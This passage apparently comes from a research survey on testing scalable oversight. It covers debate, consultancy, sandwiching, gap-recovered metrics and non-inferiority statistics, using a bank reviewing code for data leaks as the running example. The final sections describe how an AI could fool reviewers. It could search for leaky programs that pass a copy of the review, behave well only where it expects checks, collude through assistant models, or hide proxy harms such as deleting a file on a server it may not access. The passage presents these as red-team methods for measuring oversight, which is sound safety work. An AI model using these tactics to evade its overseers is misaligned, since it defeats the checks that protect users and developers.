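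None of these measures shows whether the judge had the right reason. A reviewer could reject a leaky program because of a harmless line and get full credit. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with five datasets on medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, most of them with expert notes on what is wrong with each flawed solution. In one test, models judged arguments about whether a Python program was correct. The best F1 for the verdict was 0.97, but the best model identified the actual problem in only 77% of the flawed arguments. When an argument reached the right conclusion for bad reasons, the best model found the fault 40% of the time, and human experts found it 26% of the time. The experts' low score partly reflects disagreement about what the fault was. An answer key that records reasons is therefore more informative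 than a list of verdicts, but also noisier.

### A critic for a weaker judge

The main experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 logic puzzles. Each puzzle requires inferring a rule from example grids and producing a new grid exactly. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution and defends it. Another copy of the same model, the critic, decides whether it agrees with the solution and argues for its view. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct.

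This judge can see the whole problem and the whole solution, whereas in hidden-passage reading experiments debaters can help just by quoting text the judge lacks. In the consultancy used for comparison, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. This is also fairer than the usual form, in which the consultant may have to argue for an answer it considers false.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 |
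|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant. The last two are indistinguishable from zero, in experiments that could reliably detect a gain of about 3 to 5 points. The size of the gains in logic is uncertain because there were only 120 puzzles, and the 95% interval for the two Opus models runs from 6 to 26 points.

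In the three successful pairings, debate reduced the share of incorrect solutions that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while wrongful rejections stayed roughly level. This suits the bank, for which accepting a leaky program is worse than rejecting a sound one. In a different comparison, one judge, Opus 4.5, rejected many correct solutions when it saw only the solution. Adding the critic's opening statement made it accept 33 points more of the correct solutions, but also 8.5 points more of the incorrect ones. This raised its macro-F1, but a bank using it this way would approve more leaky programs.

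Elasky and colleagues infer that debate helps under two conditions. First, the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. It isn't enough for a model to be better at checking solutions than at producing them, because that was true in all five pairings. Second, the judge must treat the critic's statement as a claim to check. When judges in the successful pairings reached correct verdicts, the transcripts show them doing their own checking at least 78% of the time in every format. For gpt-oss-20B, the figure fell from 82% under consultancy to 31% under debate, as the judge began to summarise the critic instead.

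They describe a success and a failure that illustrate the second condition. One contest problem asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, which comes from joining all the other nodes directly to the root, but the proposer's program rejected a request only if s was below n. Without a critic, the judge worked through the supplied examples and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, where the smallest possible sum is 5, and rejected the program.

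In the failure, a program gave the wrong answer for n = 0, and the critic identified the error. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote out a table of checks that wrongly listed the program as having a special case for n = 0, and it dismissed the critic's objection with high confidence.

Both conditions are plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish them. A quantity unrelated to the outcome would still have a one in ten chance of ranking all three successes above both failures, and the researchers considered at least three such quantities. The two conditions also held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, so we can't tell from these results which one matters. Elasky and colleagues present the pattern only as a good explanation of their own experiments.

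The size of the gain also depends heavily on the baseline. Replacing Qwen3.5-35B with the 122B model as judge raised macro-F1 under consultancy from 0.69 to 0.81, while under debate it stayed at about 0.84. The gain shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the stronger judge needed less help. Giving the original judge simpler instructions cut the gain to 7.3 points, again by improving consultancy. An experimenter can therefore inflate the gain by choosing a weak judge or giving it poor instructions, so the bank should also look at the final error rates.

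Later rounds of argument made almost no difference. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. These results are good evidence for asking an independent critic once, but they provide little evidence about the longer debates in the proofs.

### People and their stand-ins

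Every judge in those experiments was a model standing in for a person. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used both people and models as judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten subjects that few people know well, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated each pair over three rounds, each defending one of the statements.

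The study collected 507 human decisions under five conditions. The main result comes from 92 people who chose a statement, read a debate about it and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 right answers) to 57.6% (53). In the consultancy condition, 80 people questioned a single model instead. Their accuracy fell from 51% to 49%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

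A score of 53 out of 92 is modest, and random guessing would do at least as well about one time in eleven. The changes of mind are better evidence. After the debate, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and only 4 switched the other way. If people had answered at random after the debate, about half of the 38 who started with the right answer would have switched to the wrong one. The comparison with consultancy is weaker evidence. The two groups' final scores differ by nine points, which could easily be chance with groups of this size, and the groups had started ten points apart.

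Accuracy rose somewhat, to 65.3%, when Carro and colleagues combined the answers of three people who had read the same debate and weighted each vote by stated confidence. Letting people discuss the debate brought no improvement. Even in the best of these results, more than a third of the verdicts were wrong, on short questions with two possible answers.

The answer key also has a weakness, because no specialist checked the true statements that Carro and colleagues drew from published sources. For example, one general statement that they count as true, and use to sort people by their existing beliefs, is that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, which a specialist might well dispute.

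Results varied widely among model judges. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, from 85% to 79%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. The stronger models' training data probably included the facts already, so these models had little room to improve.

To make room for improvement, the researchers instructed some models to hold a false belief about the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 then scored 13% before the debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 4% to 20%. These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions required the models to answer from the assigned point of view but also to abandon it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The results may therefore reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions.

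A demonstration with a stand-in judge is therefore evidence about one model with one set of instructions. If the bank plans to let that same model approve programs, this is the evidence it needs. If it plans to rely on people, it has to show that the stand-in makes the same mistakes as people, by giving both the same debates and comparing their verdicts case by case. Similar error rates would not be enough, because a model and a person who each miss 5% of the leaks may miss different ones.

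Models are attractive stand-ins for human reviewers because they are cheap. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from models, about 150 times as many as from people. But the final test of a method doesn't need to be that large. If reviewers examine 300 separate leaky programs and miss none, the bank can be 95% confident that they accept at most about 1 in 100 such programs. At an hour each, this would take 300 hours of professional time, plus the time needed to review the sound programs. The bank could use models to choose among protocols and save its human reviewers for testing the best one.

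### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

People working without a critic miss many faults even in code short enough to read in full. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short tasks each. In each task, a coding agent wrote a single function and the participant decided when it was ready to hand over. Two functions were correct, two had silent defects that passed the automatic checks, and two had visible defects that failed the checks and came with a comment explaining the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

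Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a result, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues say that people readily identified the visible defects, as expected, since a comment pointed to the fault and participants could not submit the function until the checks passed. The success rate on silent defects ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall figure depends heavily on the defects chosen. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, and people who rated themselves advanced fixed 57%.

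Participants' confidence gave almost no warning of silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where one survived, the participant rated their confidence that the function met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. Their success rate on silent defects rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, but their confidence barely changed. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

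Most participants checked the agent's work, but often in ways that could not reveal the defect. In one task the agent had to total a member's charges, and its function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose this defect, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. In 35 of the 71 cases participants produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of these they didn't realise what the evidence meant, and in another four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

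A critic could have supplied the missing evidence in the other 36 cases, so one is worth trying. But the five misread results show that people can approve code even with proof of an error in front of them, as gpt-oss-20B did when it imagined a special case.

The experiment may also overstate how well human reviewers do, because two thirds of the agent's first attempts were wrong. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct function came in between. The second figure comes from only six people and could be due to chance, but it fits the common experience that people stop looking hard when everything seems to work. If nearly all the bank's programs are sound, its test should use a similar mix, which makes the test much bigger. If one program in ten is leaky, the test needs 2,700 sound programs alongside the 300 leaky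 ones.

### Tasks that nobody can check

All of these experiments need tasks that somebody can check. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that methods that do well in their tests may work only where ground truth exists.

The critic could lose its advantage over the judge on tasks where nobody can measure that advantage. A contest program is wrong if some input makes it fail, so a critic can win by naming that input. A doubtful causal assumption in a research plan is harder to test. Models are also especially good at checkable tasks, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that they lag in areas such as creative writing and the design of experiments, where no program can mark the answers. Recchia and colleagues also point out that the flaws they deliberately introduced may not resemble the errors of a deceptive model.

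Elasky and colleagues reply that if they had started with uncheckable tasks, they could not have told whether the judges' verdicts were right. They hope the mechanism will carry over to such tasks. For example, a critic might narrow the vague question of whether an experiment is sound to a specific one, such as whether the two groups of patients differed before treatment, which a judge may be able to answer. They say their results do not yet show that the mechanism carries over.

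They also advise anyone who wants to use debate on a new kind of task to label a small sample first, then measure whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The bank could do this by paying a team to spend months on 20 programs. The advice doesn't help with tasks where nobody can label even 20 examples.

The objection is weaker when a judge fails than when it succeeds. A judge that can't confirm that a short program breaks at n = 0 is unlikely to do better with a research plan. The bank can therefore use checkable tasks to rule out judges and protocols, even if it doubts that success on them would carry over to its own programs.

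Successes are more persuasive if they continue as tasks get harder to check. Elasky and colleagues plan to move from contest problems to mathematics marked against a list of criteria, then to long records of a coding agent's actions, and finally to research proposals. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge but the overseer cannot. These would fill some of the gaps between stages, although experts will disagree more often as the questions become less clear-cut. At each stage, experimenters should record whether the judge found the real flaw, because a judge who has instead learned to distrust a certain style of writing will fail when the style changes. A judge who rejects a bad solution because of its actual error may be able to do the same on other tasks.

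## Comparisons with overseers who can see the whole object

The bank can use a list of known leaks to work out how often its reviewers are wrong, but not how many of their errors come from the one-hour limit. To find that out, it has to give other reviewers the whole program and six months to read it, then compare the two groups' results.

### Novices, experts and a model in between

Cotra proposed a general form of this comparison in 2021, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers pick a task at which an AI model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts, hence the name "sandwiching". The ordinary people try to get reliable work from the model without the experts, who only grade the result at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model trained on both research and nonsense.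 They may not consult doctors or textbooks, and they have to decide for themselves when the advice is good enough.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified trial in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People had five minutes to answer each four-option question about a short story of about 5,000 words, which takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. They could ask a chat model about the story, and the model had the full text. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset that most of the later debate experiments also use.

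| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A person alone, in five minutes | 48.6% |
| The model alone | 59.2% |
| The model alone, reasoning 20 times and keeping the best attempt | 66.9% |
| A person with the model, in five minutes | 76.8% |
| People with unlimited time to read the story | 93.5% |

A fair comparison needs to score people working alone, the model working alone, people working with the model, and readers with unlimited time against the same answer key. The first two scores show whether people and the model do better together than either does alone. If the model had scored 85% by itself, people who reached 76.8% with its help would have made its answers less accurate. The readers with unlimited time show how much accuracy was lost in the short session.

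The trial was small, and its last arm uses a figure published by other researchers. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one of the five participants, who scored 89% alone in five minutes. The exclusion was justified because sandwiching requires people who are worse at the task than the model, but this participant did better without AI than the others did on average with it. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which reviewers of real programs never do.

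### How much of the gap a method closes

Performance gap recovered puts three of these arms into one number:

> performance gap recovered = (method − unaided) / (full access − unaided)

Suppose reviewers judge 60% of programs correctly with an hour and no help, 81% with an hour and a debate, and 95% with six months. The debate recovers (81 − 60)/(95 − 60) = 21/35, or 60%, of the gap in accuracy between an hour without help and six months. A method that doesn't help recovers 0%, and one that makes reviewers as accurate in an hour as they are in six months recovers 100%.

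In Bowman and colleagues' trial, individuals scored 48.6% without the model and 76.8% with it, while a team of readers who could see the whole text scored 93.5%. By these figures, the method recovered 63% of the gap, but they compare individuals with a team. Four people with the model who pooled their answers, weighting each by confidence, scored 86.0%, and four people without it scored 50.0%. When teams are compared with teams, the method recovered 83% of the gap. Comparing one person using the method with a team of experts therefore understates what the method achieves.

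The ratio also becomes unstable when the gap is small. If unaided reviewers score 90% and full-access reviewers score 92%, a one-point improvement closes half the gap. A weak baseline also inflates the ratio, as it does any other measure of gain.

### Stories that the judge cannot read

The first experiments with debate on QuALITY let the judges look at the story. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid 14 writers to read the stories and argue for one of two answers, with supporting quotes. They then gave 194 other people 90 seconds to answer each question. Some of these judges saw only the story, some also saw both sides' quotes, and some saw the story, quotes and arguments. On the questions with the most tempting wrong answers, about half the total, adding quotes raised accuracy from 68.0% to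 73.3%, but adding arguments as well did not raise it further (71.7%).

One possible reason was that neither writer had replied to the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group added written rebuttals and gave the judges five minutes. Judges with the story and quotes answered 74.8% of questions correctly, compared with 72.2% for judges who also read the arguments and rebuttals. The difference was not statistically significant.

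Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, withheld the story from the judge. She saw only what the debaters wrote and the quotes they chose, which the software confirmed were word for word. Most of the debaters belonged to New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a significant difference (p = 0.04), although the debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy four months after the debates began, and the set of debaters changed over time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer had an advantage, with judges right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. About a third of what the GPT-4 debaters quoted was text they had already shown.

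Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, improved AI models' debates by having GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to persuade. Their judges didn't see the story either.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
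| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | no such arm |

With a model as judge, debate recovered about 60% of the gap. For people the figure is uncertain, because the study had no group of people who judged with access to the whole story. Khan and colleagues cite earlier readers who scored 89% on similar questions. They treat that score as a minimum for full-access readers, because they kept only questions that every earlier reader had answered correctly. If full-access readers would score exactly 89%, debate recovered 28 of the 29 percentage points in the gap, or 97%. If they would score 100%, it recovered 28 of 40, or 70%.

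All these results came from one kind of fiction. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covered nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four language models as judges. Three of the tasks hid an article from the judge. On these, debate beat both consultancy and unaided guessing for every judge except the weakest, the small model Gemma 7B. Giving the judge the article worked better than debate, even for Gemma.

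On most of the other tasks, such as mathematics and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy, but compared with answering alone, it helped GPT-3.5 only a little (p = 0.037) and gave Gemini 1.0 Pro no significant benefit. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as capable as the debaters, did worse with a debate than without one. Kenton and colleagues say that strong evidence for debate would be a judge clearly doing better with it than alone, or better still, doing as well as a judge who reads the article. They found neither.

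A debater or consultant could also choose which answer to defend, and it chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden article. When a lone consultant chose wrongly, judges usually accepted its answer. They caught many more of these errors when a second model argued the other side, but they also rejected more correct answers.

### Finding evidence and weighing it

Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the whole story, because the debaters' easiest way of helping is to quote relevant passages she has no other way to see. When she has the full text, they can only direct her to a passage she might have found herself or help her reason about the story.

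Khan and colleagues separated the effects of quotes and arguments by removing parts of the debates. Their model judges were most accurate when they saw only quotes, less accurate with quotes and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. Free-text arguments gave the dishonest debater more room to mislead. Of 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on quotes. When human judges reached the wrong verdict after a debate, it was usually because the debater defending the right answer had picked poor quotes. These results agree with what Parrish and colleagues found two years earlier, so the gains from debate when judges can't see the story are mainly evidence that debaters can find the right passage.

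Rebuttals may make judges slightly more accurate on hard questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared debate with a baseline in which two consultants argued for opposite answers without responding to each other. On easy questions, judges scored 82.2% with the baseline and 82.5% with debate. On hard questions, they scored 62.0% with the baseline and 65.7% with debate.

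Finding the right evidence doesn't help a judge who can't assess it. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had reached the wrong verdict. In 11, the judge had made its own logical error, often after the losing debater had pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument.

The bank's reviewer is in a situation somewhere between these experiments. She is allowed to open any line of the program but doesn't have time to open most of them, so she is more like the judges who had 90 seconds with a story than those who never saw it. Much of her difficulty is searching, so a debater who leads her to the right 50 lines in a million could help a great deal, even if his commentary is worthless. If she can't recognise the leak when she sees it, she needs the debaters' arguments as well, and that kind of help is less dependable. The bank can measure the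 two kinds of help separately by adding an arm in which reviewers see the lines the debaters picked but not their arguments.

### When checking a few facts makes judges worse

In a small experiment from 2026, letting the judge of a debate look up a few facts made its decisions worse. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, debated 106 questions about three invented worlds, with three debates per question. Both debaters had a page-length description of the relevant world. The judge, also a language model, did not, but it could ask a separate model whether the description supported a particular assertion. The separate model could answer yes, no or not addressed. The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest side won.

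| Judge | No lookups | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

The larger judge's new errors mostly began when the lookup marked a true statement by the honest debater as false. For example, the judge asked whether the text said that one party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it, and the lookup answered "no", which made the honest debater appear to be lying. The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant claim, then believed the dishonest debater because the lookup had confirmed it.

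A better lookup tool might remove the first kind of error. The second is harder to remove, and people make it too. A debater who expects spot checks could fill a dishonest argument with accurate but irrelevant facts.

In this experiment, the larger judge was already right 98% of the time without lookups, so it had almost no room to improve. The result for 20 lookups is based on only 39 debates, and no losses in 39 is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 7%. No judge read the full description, so this experiment also lacks a full-access arm. Even so, the bank shouldn't assume that a reviewer with partial access will perform between one with none and one who sees everything. It has to test her with the amount of access she will have on the job.

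### Supervising summaries of unread books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had overseers work on longer texts than those in the QuALITY experiments, using novels that averaged more than 100,000 words. A version of GPT-3 summarised each short passage of a book. The researchers joined about a dozen of these summaries, had the model summarise the result, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. People trained the model by writing their own summaries and by choosing the better of two that it had produced. They judged each summary only against the text it was made from. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of the model's earlier summaries, so a person could approve the summary of a novel without reading any of the novel itself.

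For their final, full-access comparison, Wu and colleagues took the 40 most popular books of 2020, none of which the model had seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote a summary and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5, scores that readers sometimes also gave to human summaries. On average, the model's summaries were still significantly worse than the human ones.

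Readers also rated the whole-book summaries lower than people had rated the model's work at any single step. Each step could look acceptable to someone who saw only its input, while the errors added up. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand in a dance, but the model, which saw only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. A person checking the summary at the next level would see the proposal in the input and have no reason to object. Wu and colleagues also worry about losing themes that build through small details, such as growing resentment, because each detail may be too minor to be included even in the first round of summaries.

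This is good evidence about the summaries that such oversight produces, but it doesn't directly measure how well the overseers judge. Experimenters could measure that by asking people who haven't read a book to choose between two finished summaries, using the lower-level summaries as a guide, and counting how often readers of the book make the same choice. Wu and colleagues' readers agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time about which of two model summaries was better, so the realistic ceiling is about 80%, and guessing gives 50%. If non-readers matched the readers 74% of the time, they would have recovered 80% of the gap between guessing and the ceiling (24 of 30 percentage points).

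### Experts with full access make mistakes

A full-access overseer's verdicts are not a reliable answer key, because they can be wrong too. Suppose the bank's six-month reviewers are right about 90% of programs, and its one-hour reviewers agree with them 90% of the time. The one-hour reviewers are right about 80% of programs if the six-month reviewers are right in every disagreement, and 100% if the six-month reviewers are wrong in every one. The bank can't work out the one-hour reviewers' accuracy from the rate of agreement alone, so it has to score both groups against leaks whose location it already knows.

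Even with a separate answer key, a perfect judge would rarely score 100%, because some of the official answers are arguable or wrong. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters, who had read the stories, whether the official answers were correct. The debaters considered about 10% arguable and another 3% probably or definitely wrong. From this the researchers estimated that a perfect judge would score about 92.5%. Their two best judges nevertheless got all 36 of their debates right. With so few debates this could be luck, but people can also learn to guess which answer the question writer had in mind, a skill that doesn't help with real oversight.

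Reviewers who can read everything may still read carelessly. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* left most of the silent defects in place. If the bank's six-month reviewers skim, its one-hour reviewers will look almost as good. The bank should therefore plant leaks in the full-access arm too, and distrust a large recovered gap if reviewers in that arm miss many of them.

### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

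Suppose the bank gives 50 programs to six-month reviewers, who judge 45 correctly, and 50 to one-hour reviewers with a debate, who judge 40 correctly. A standard test finds no significant difference (p is about 0.16). The best estimate is still that the one-hour reviews with a debate double the error rate, but the trial was too small to rule out chance. It would be a serious mistake to conclude that the two kinds of review are equally good, because by that standard anyone could show equality by running a small enough trial.

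The null results on QuALITY should be read with the same care. Parrish and colleagues' judges scored 2.6 points lower with arguments and rebuttals than without them, which is compatible with the arguments having no effect or doing some harm.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The bank first decides how much accuracy it is willing to give up, say 5 percentage points. It then assumes that the short review is worse than the full one by at least that much, and looks for evidence strong enough to reject the assumption. If both reviews are really 90% accurate, each arm needs about

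> n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) / 0.05² ≈ 445

independent judgments. The 1.645 gives the bank at most a 5% chance of accepting a method that is in fact 5 points worse. The 0.842 gives it an 80% chance of accepting one that is equally good.

Suppose the full-access reviewers judge 400 of 445 programs correctly and the one-hour reviewers judge 395 correctly. The difference is 1.1 points, but allowing for chance, it could be as large as 4.5 points. That is within the margin, so the one-hour review passes. If the one-hour reviewers had judged 390 correctly, the loss could be as large as 5.7 points and the one-hour review would fail, although an ordinary test would find no significant difference in either case.

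A 5-point margin is far too wide for this bank, which wants to accept at most 1 leaky program in 100. With reviewers who are 99% accurate and a margin of 1 point, the formula gives about 1,220 judgments in each arm.

The judgments also have to be independent. Khan and colleagues collected 953 judgments in their main test, but these came from only 21 people judging 47 questions, and judgments on the same question tend to be right or wrong together. If ten reviewers judge each program and the correlation between any two of their judgments is 0.2, the bank needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many judgments, or 1,246 instead of 445.

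For short stories, 445 full readings take at most about 220 hours, but the same number of full reviews of the bank's programs, at six months each, would take about 220 years. The bank could run the test on much smaller programs, but the result might not carry over to large ones. It could also use planted leaks, assume that a full-access reviewer would catch them all, and check whether its one-hour reviewers' catch rate is within the margin of 100%. This test is stricter than a real comparison, so passing it is more convincing, but a good method could fail it.

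### What each verdict costs

An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the effort behind it. Michael and colleagues built the judge's effort into her score:

> score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge gives to the right answer and t is the number of times she asks for another round. A judge who answers 50% at the start scores −1. The average score was −0.89 for debate and −1.24 for consultancy, so consultancy judges would on average have scored better by answering 50% at the start. Debate judges were right 84% of the time but averaged only slightly above −1, partly because confident mistakes lower the score heavily. For example, a judge who gives the right answer a 5% chance scores below −4.

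The judge's time is only part of the expense. In the same study, two people had to read each story so that the judge didn't have to, and Khan and colleagues' models wrote 16 drafts of every argument. The added expense may not matter much if the debaters are cheap models and the judge is an expensive professional, but a bank can't tell whether it does unless experimenters report it. Wu and colleagues do compare costs, and report that collecting each piece of training data from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much.

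Extra people can also make a method look better than it is. Khan and colleagues raised accuracy after debates from 88% to between 95% and 98% by combining up to six judges' verdicts. If the bank did this, it should compare the result with what six unaided reviewers achieve together, or with what one achieves in six hours.

The cheapest arrangement may be to use full access only when the limited judge is unsure. When Khan and colleagues set aside every debate verdict in which the judge was less than 75% confident, they kept 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those rose to 94%. If the bank's reviewers did equally well, the bank could settle 65 of every 100 programs in an hour each, with about four wrong verdicts, and pay for six-month reviews of the other 35.

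## Test cases built to fool the overseer

That estimate of about four wrong verdicts in 65 assumes the bank's future programs will resemble the ones in its test. The assumption is reasonable if the people or AI systems writing the programs never learn what reviewers miss, but it fails if an AI can find out.

Suppose reviewers accept only 1 in 100 leaky programs chosen at random, which meets the bank's requirement. An AI writes many leaky versions of a program, tries each on a copy of the review, and submits one that passes. If each version passes or fails independently, the AI has a 63% chance of finding one that passes with 100 versions and a 99% chance with 500. The reviewers then accept almost every leaky program they see.

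The risk that an AI will exploit its overseer's mistakes depends on what the AI gains from approval. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers a main AI system and a helper model that checks it. The main system is more likely to exploit the helper if it is trained on the helper's verdicts or understands its own situation. It is less likely to do so if its goal has little to do with the helper's output. An overseer's average accuracy is therefore a decent guide to how well it judges code from a contractor who never hears which submissions passed, but a poor one when the code comes from an AI trained on the verdicts.

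### Attacking the review itself

In 2023, the AI safety researchers Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt proposed measuring this weakness directly. They suggested looking for models that make the oversight fail, whereas most adversarial testing looks for inputs that make a model fail. A red team, a group assigned to attack the system, trains an AI to do things that the overseer approves of but that other information shows to be bad. If a capable red team can't do this, the developers have evidence that this AI can't fool this overseer on this kind of task, though they need to test again for a new model or a new use.

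One way to train such an AI is to mix two scores:

> reward = α × (overseer's score) − (1 − α) × (score based on the better information)

With α = 1, this is ordinary training for approval. As the red team lowers α, the AI trades some approval for more harm. The red team trains at several values of α and records how much harm each AI does and how much approval it loses.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt suggest a rough rule that an AI has fooled the overseer if its average score beats the bottom tenth of normal training results and none of its actions scores much worse than anything a normally trained AI does. Suppose normally trained AIs get about 90 of every 100 programs approved. If the red team's AI also gets 90 approved and 40 of those leak, the review has failed badly. If every AI that slips in more than two leaks gets fewer than 70 programs approved, the review has worked well.

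A misaligned model could pass a sandwiching test, in which experts only grade the results, by behaving well where it suspects they will check and badly elsewhere. The adversarial test prevents this by rewarding bad behaviour in the test itself. But a training method that makes models behave better without improving the overseer's judgement doesn't score any higher on it. Shlegeris and Greenblatt would use both tests.

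The attack covers the whole review, including the reviewers, their tools and what they learn about results. If AI assistants help the reviewers, the red team has to be free to train the assistants too, since they might collude with the program's author. Shlegeris and Greenblatt could not find a formal rule for scoring this case. Every rule they tried had a counterexample, though they thought the counterexamples were unrealistic and expected common sense to settle most disputes.

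### Four ways to know better than the overseer

The red team needs information that the overseer lacks. The simplest way to get it is to have reviewers with full access recheck some of the programs that pass the one-hour review. Each program they reject counts as a failure. The bank can run this test on its real programs, but it will miss any fault that these reviewers miss. An AI that has to wait months for each score will also be very slow to learn how to fool the reviewers.

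Testers can get faster answers by using a proxy failure, an easily observed bad outcome that stands in for one that is hard to observe. In Shlegeris and Greenblatt's example, developers fear that a model writing code for their data centre will secretly break the centre's security. The red team trains the model to write code that looks fine to the overseer but, when run, deletes a particular file on a server the model isn't authorized to access. Anyone can then check whether the file is still there. The bank could put a fictional customer in a test database and check whether the name appears on an outside machine that the bank also controls.

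When no one can reliably judge an AI's answers in one field, testers can move the test to a field where experts can. Suppose mathematicians in a new field worry that an AI is giving them bad research advice. The testers switch to number theory and recruit overseers who know as little about it as those mathematicians know about their new field. The red team then trains the AI to give advice that these overseers like but expert number theorists reject. For forecasts, the testers can use a past event and show the overseer only what people knew beforehand.

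Contradictions can expose a failure even when nobody knows the right answer. The red team trains two copies of an AI to contradict each other while both win approval. One copy might report that a program deletes card numbers after each payment, and the other that it keeps them for a year. If reviewers approve both reports, each reviewer having seen only one, at least one approval is wrong. If this happens on 30 of 200 questions, at least 30 of the 400 verdicts, or 7.5%, are wrong. Finding no contradictions proves much less, because the reviewers may share a false belief that makes them accept only one particular wrong answer. Testers therefore still need some questions whose answers they know.

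### Whether the proxy is as hard to hide as the real failure

The file-deletion test assumes that the AI could get away with deleting the file if and only if it could get away with the harm that developers fear. Shlegeris and Greenblatt find this plausible because both acts begin with the same difficult step, gaining the ability to run commands on the server. After that, the AI needs either one visible command or several subtle ones.

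The bank needs different halves of this assumption for different results. To trust a clean result, it needs to know that an AI able to hide a real leak could also hide the test leak. To act on a failure, it needs to know that an AI able to hide the test leak could also hide a real one. If the first half is wrong, the bank might rely on a review that lets real leaks through, whereas a mistake about the second might lead it to waste money by scrapping a sound review. When in doubt, the bank should therefore choose a test leak that is easier to hide than a real one.

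The invented customer may fail this requirement. The program has to contact an unfamiliar machine to send the name, and reviewers can search for outside connections. A real leak might be two extra columns in a legitimate monthly report to a supplier. Reviewers could catch every test leak by searching for unfamiliar connections and still miss those columns.

Bowkis and colleagues set out three conditions for a similar substitution, training a model on a checkable task instead of the true one. Success on the checkable task must reliably indicate success on the true one, this link must still hold after the move from training to real use, and the model must still succeed on the checkable task in real use. The bank can test the first condition by collecting leaks found in its old programs and comparing how often reviewers catch those with how often they catch proxies, though no such comparison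 can include leaks that nobody has found. The second condition is harder to test because the link might hold for small programs but not for large ones.

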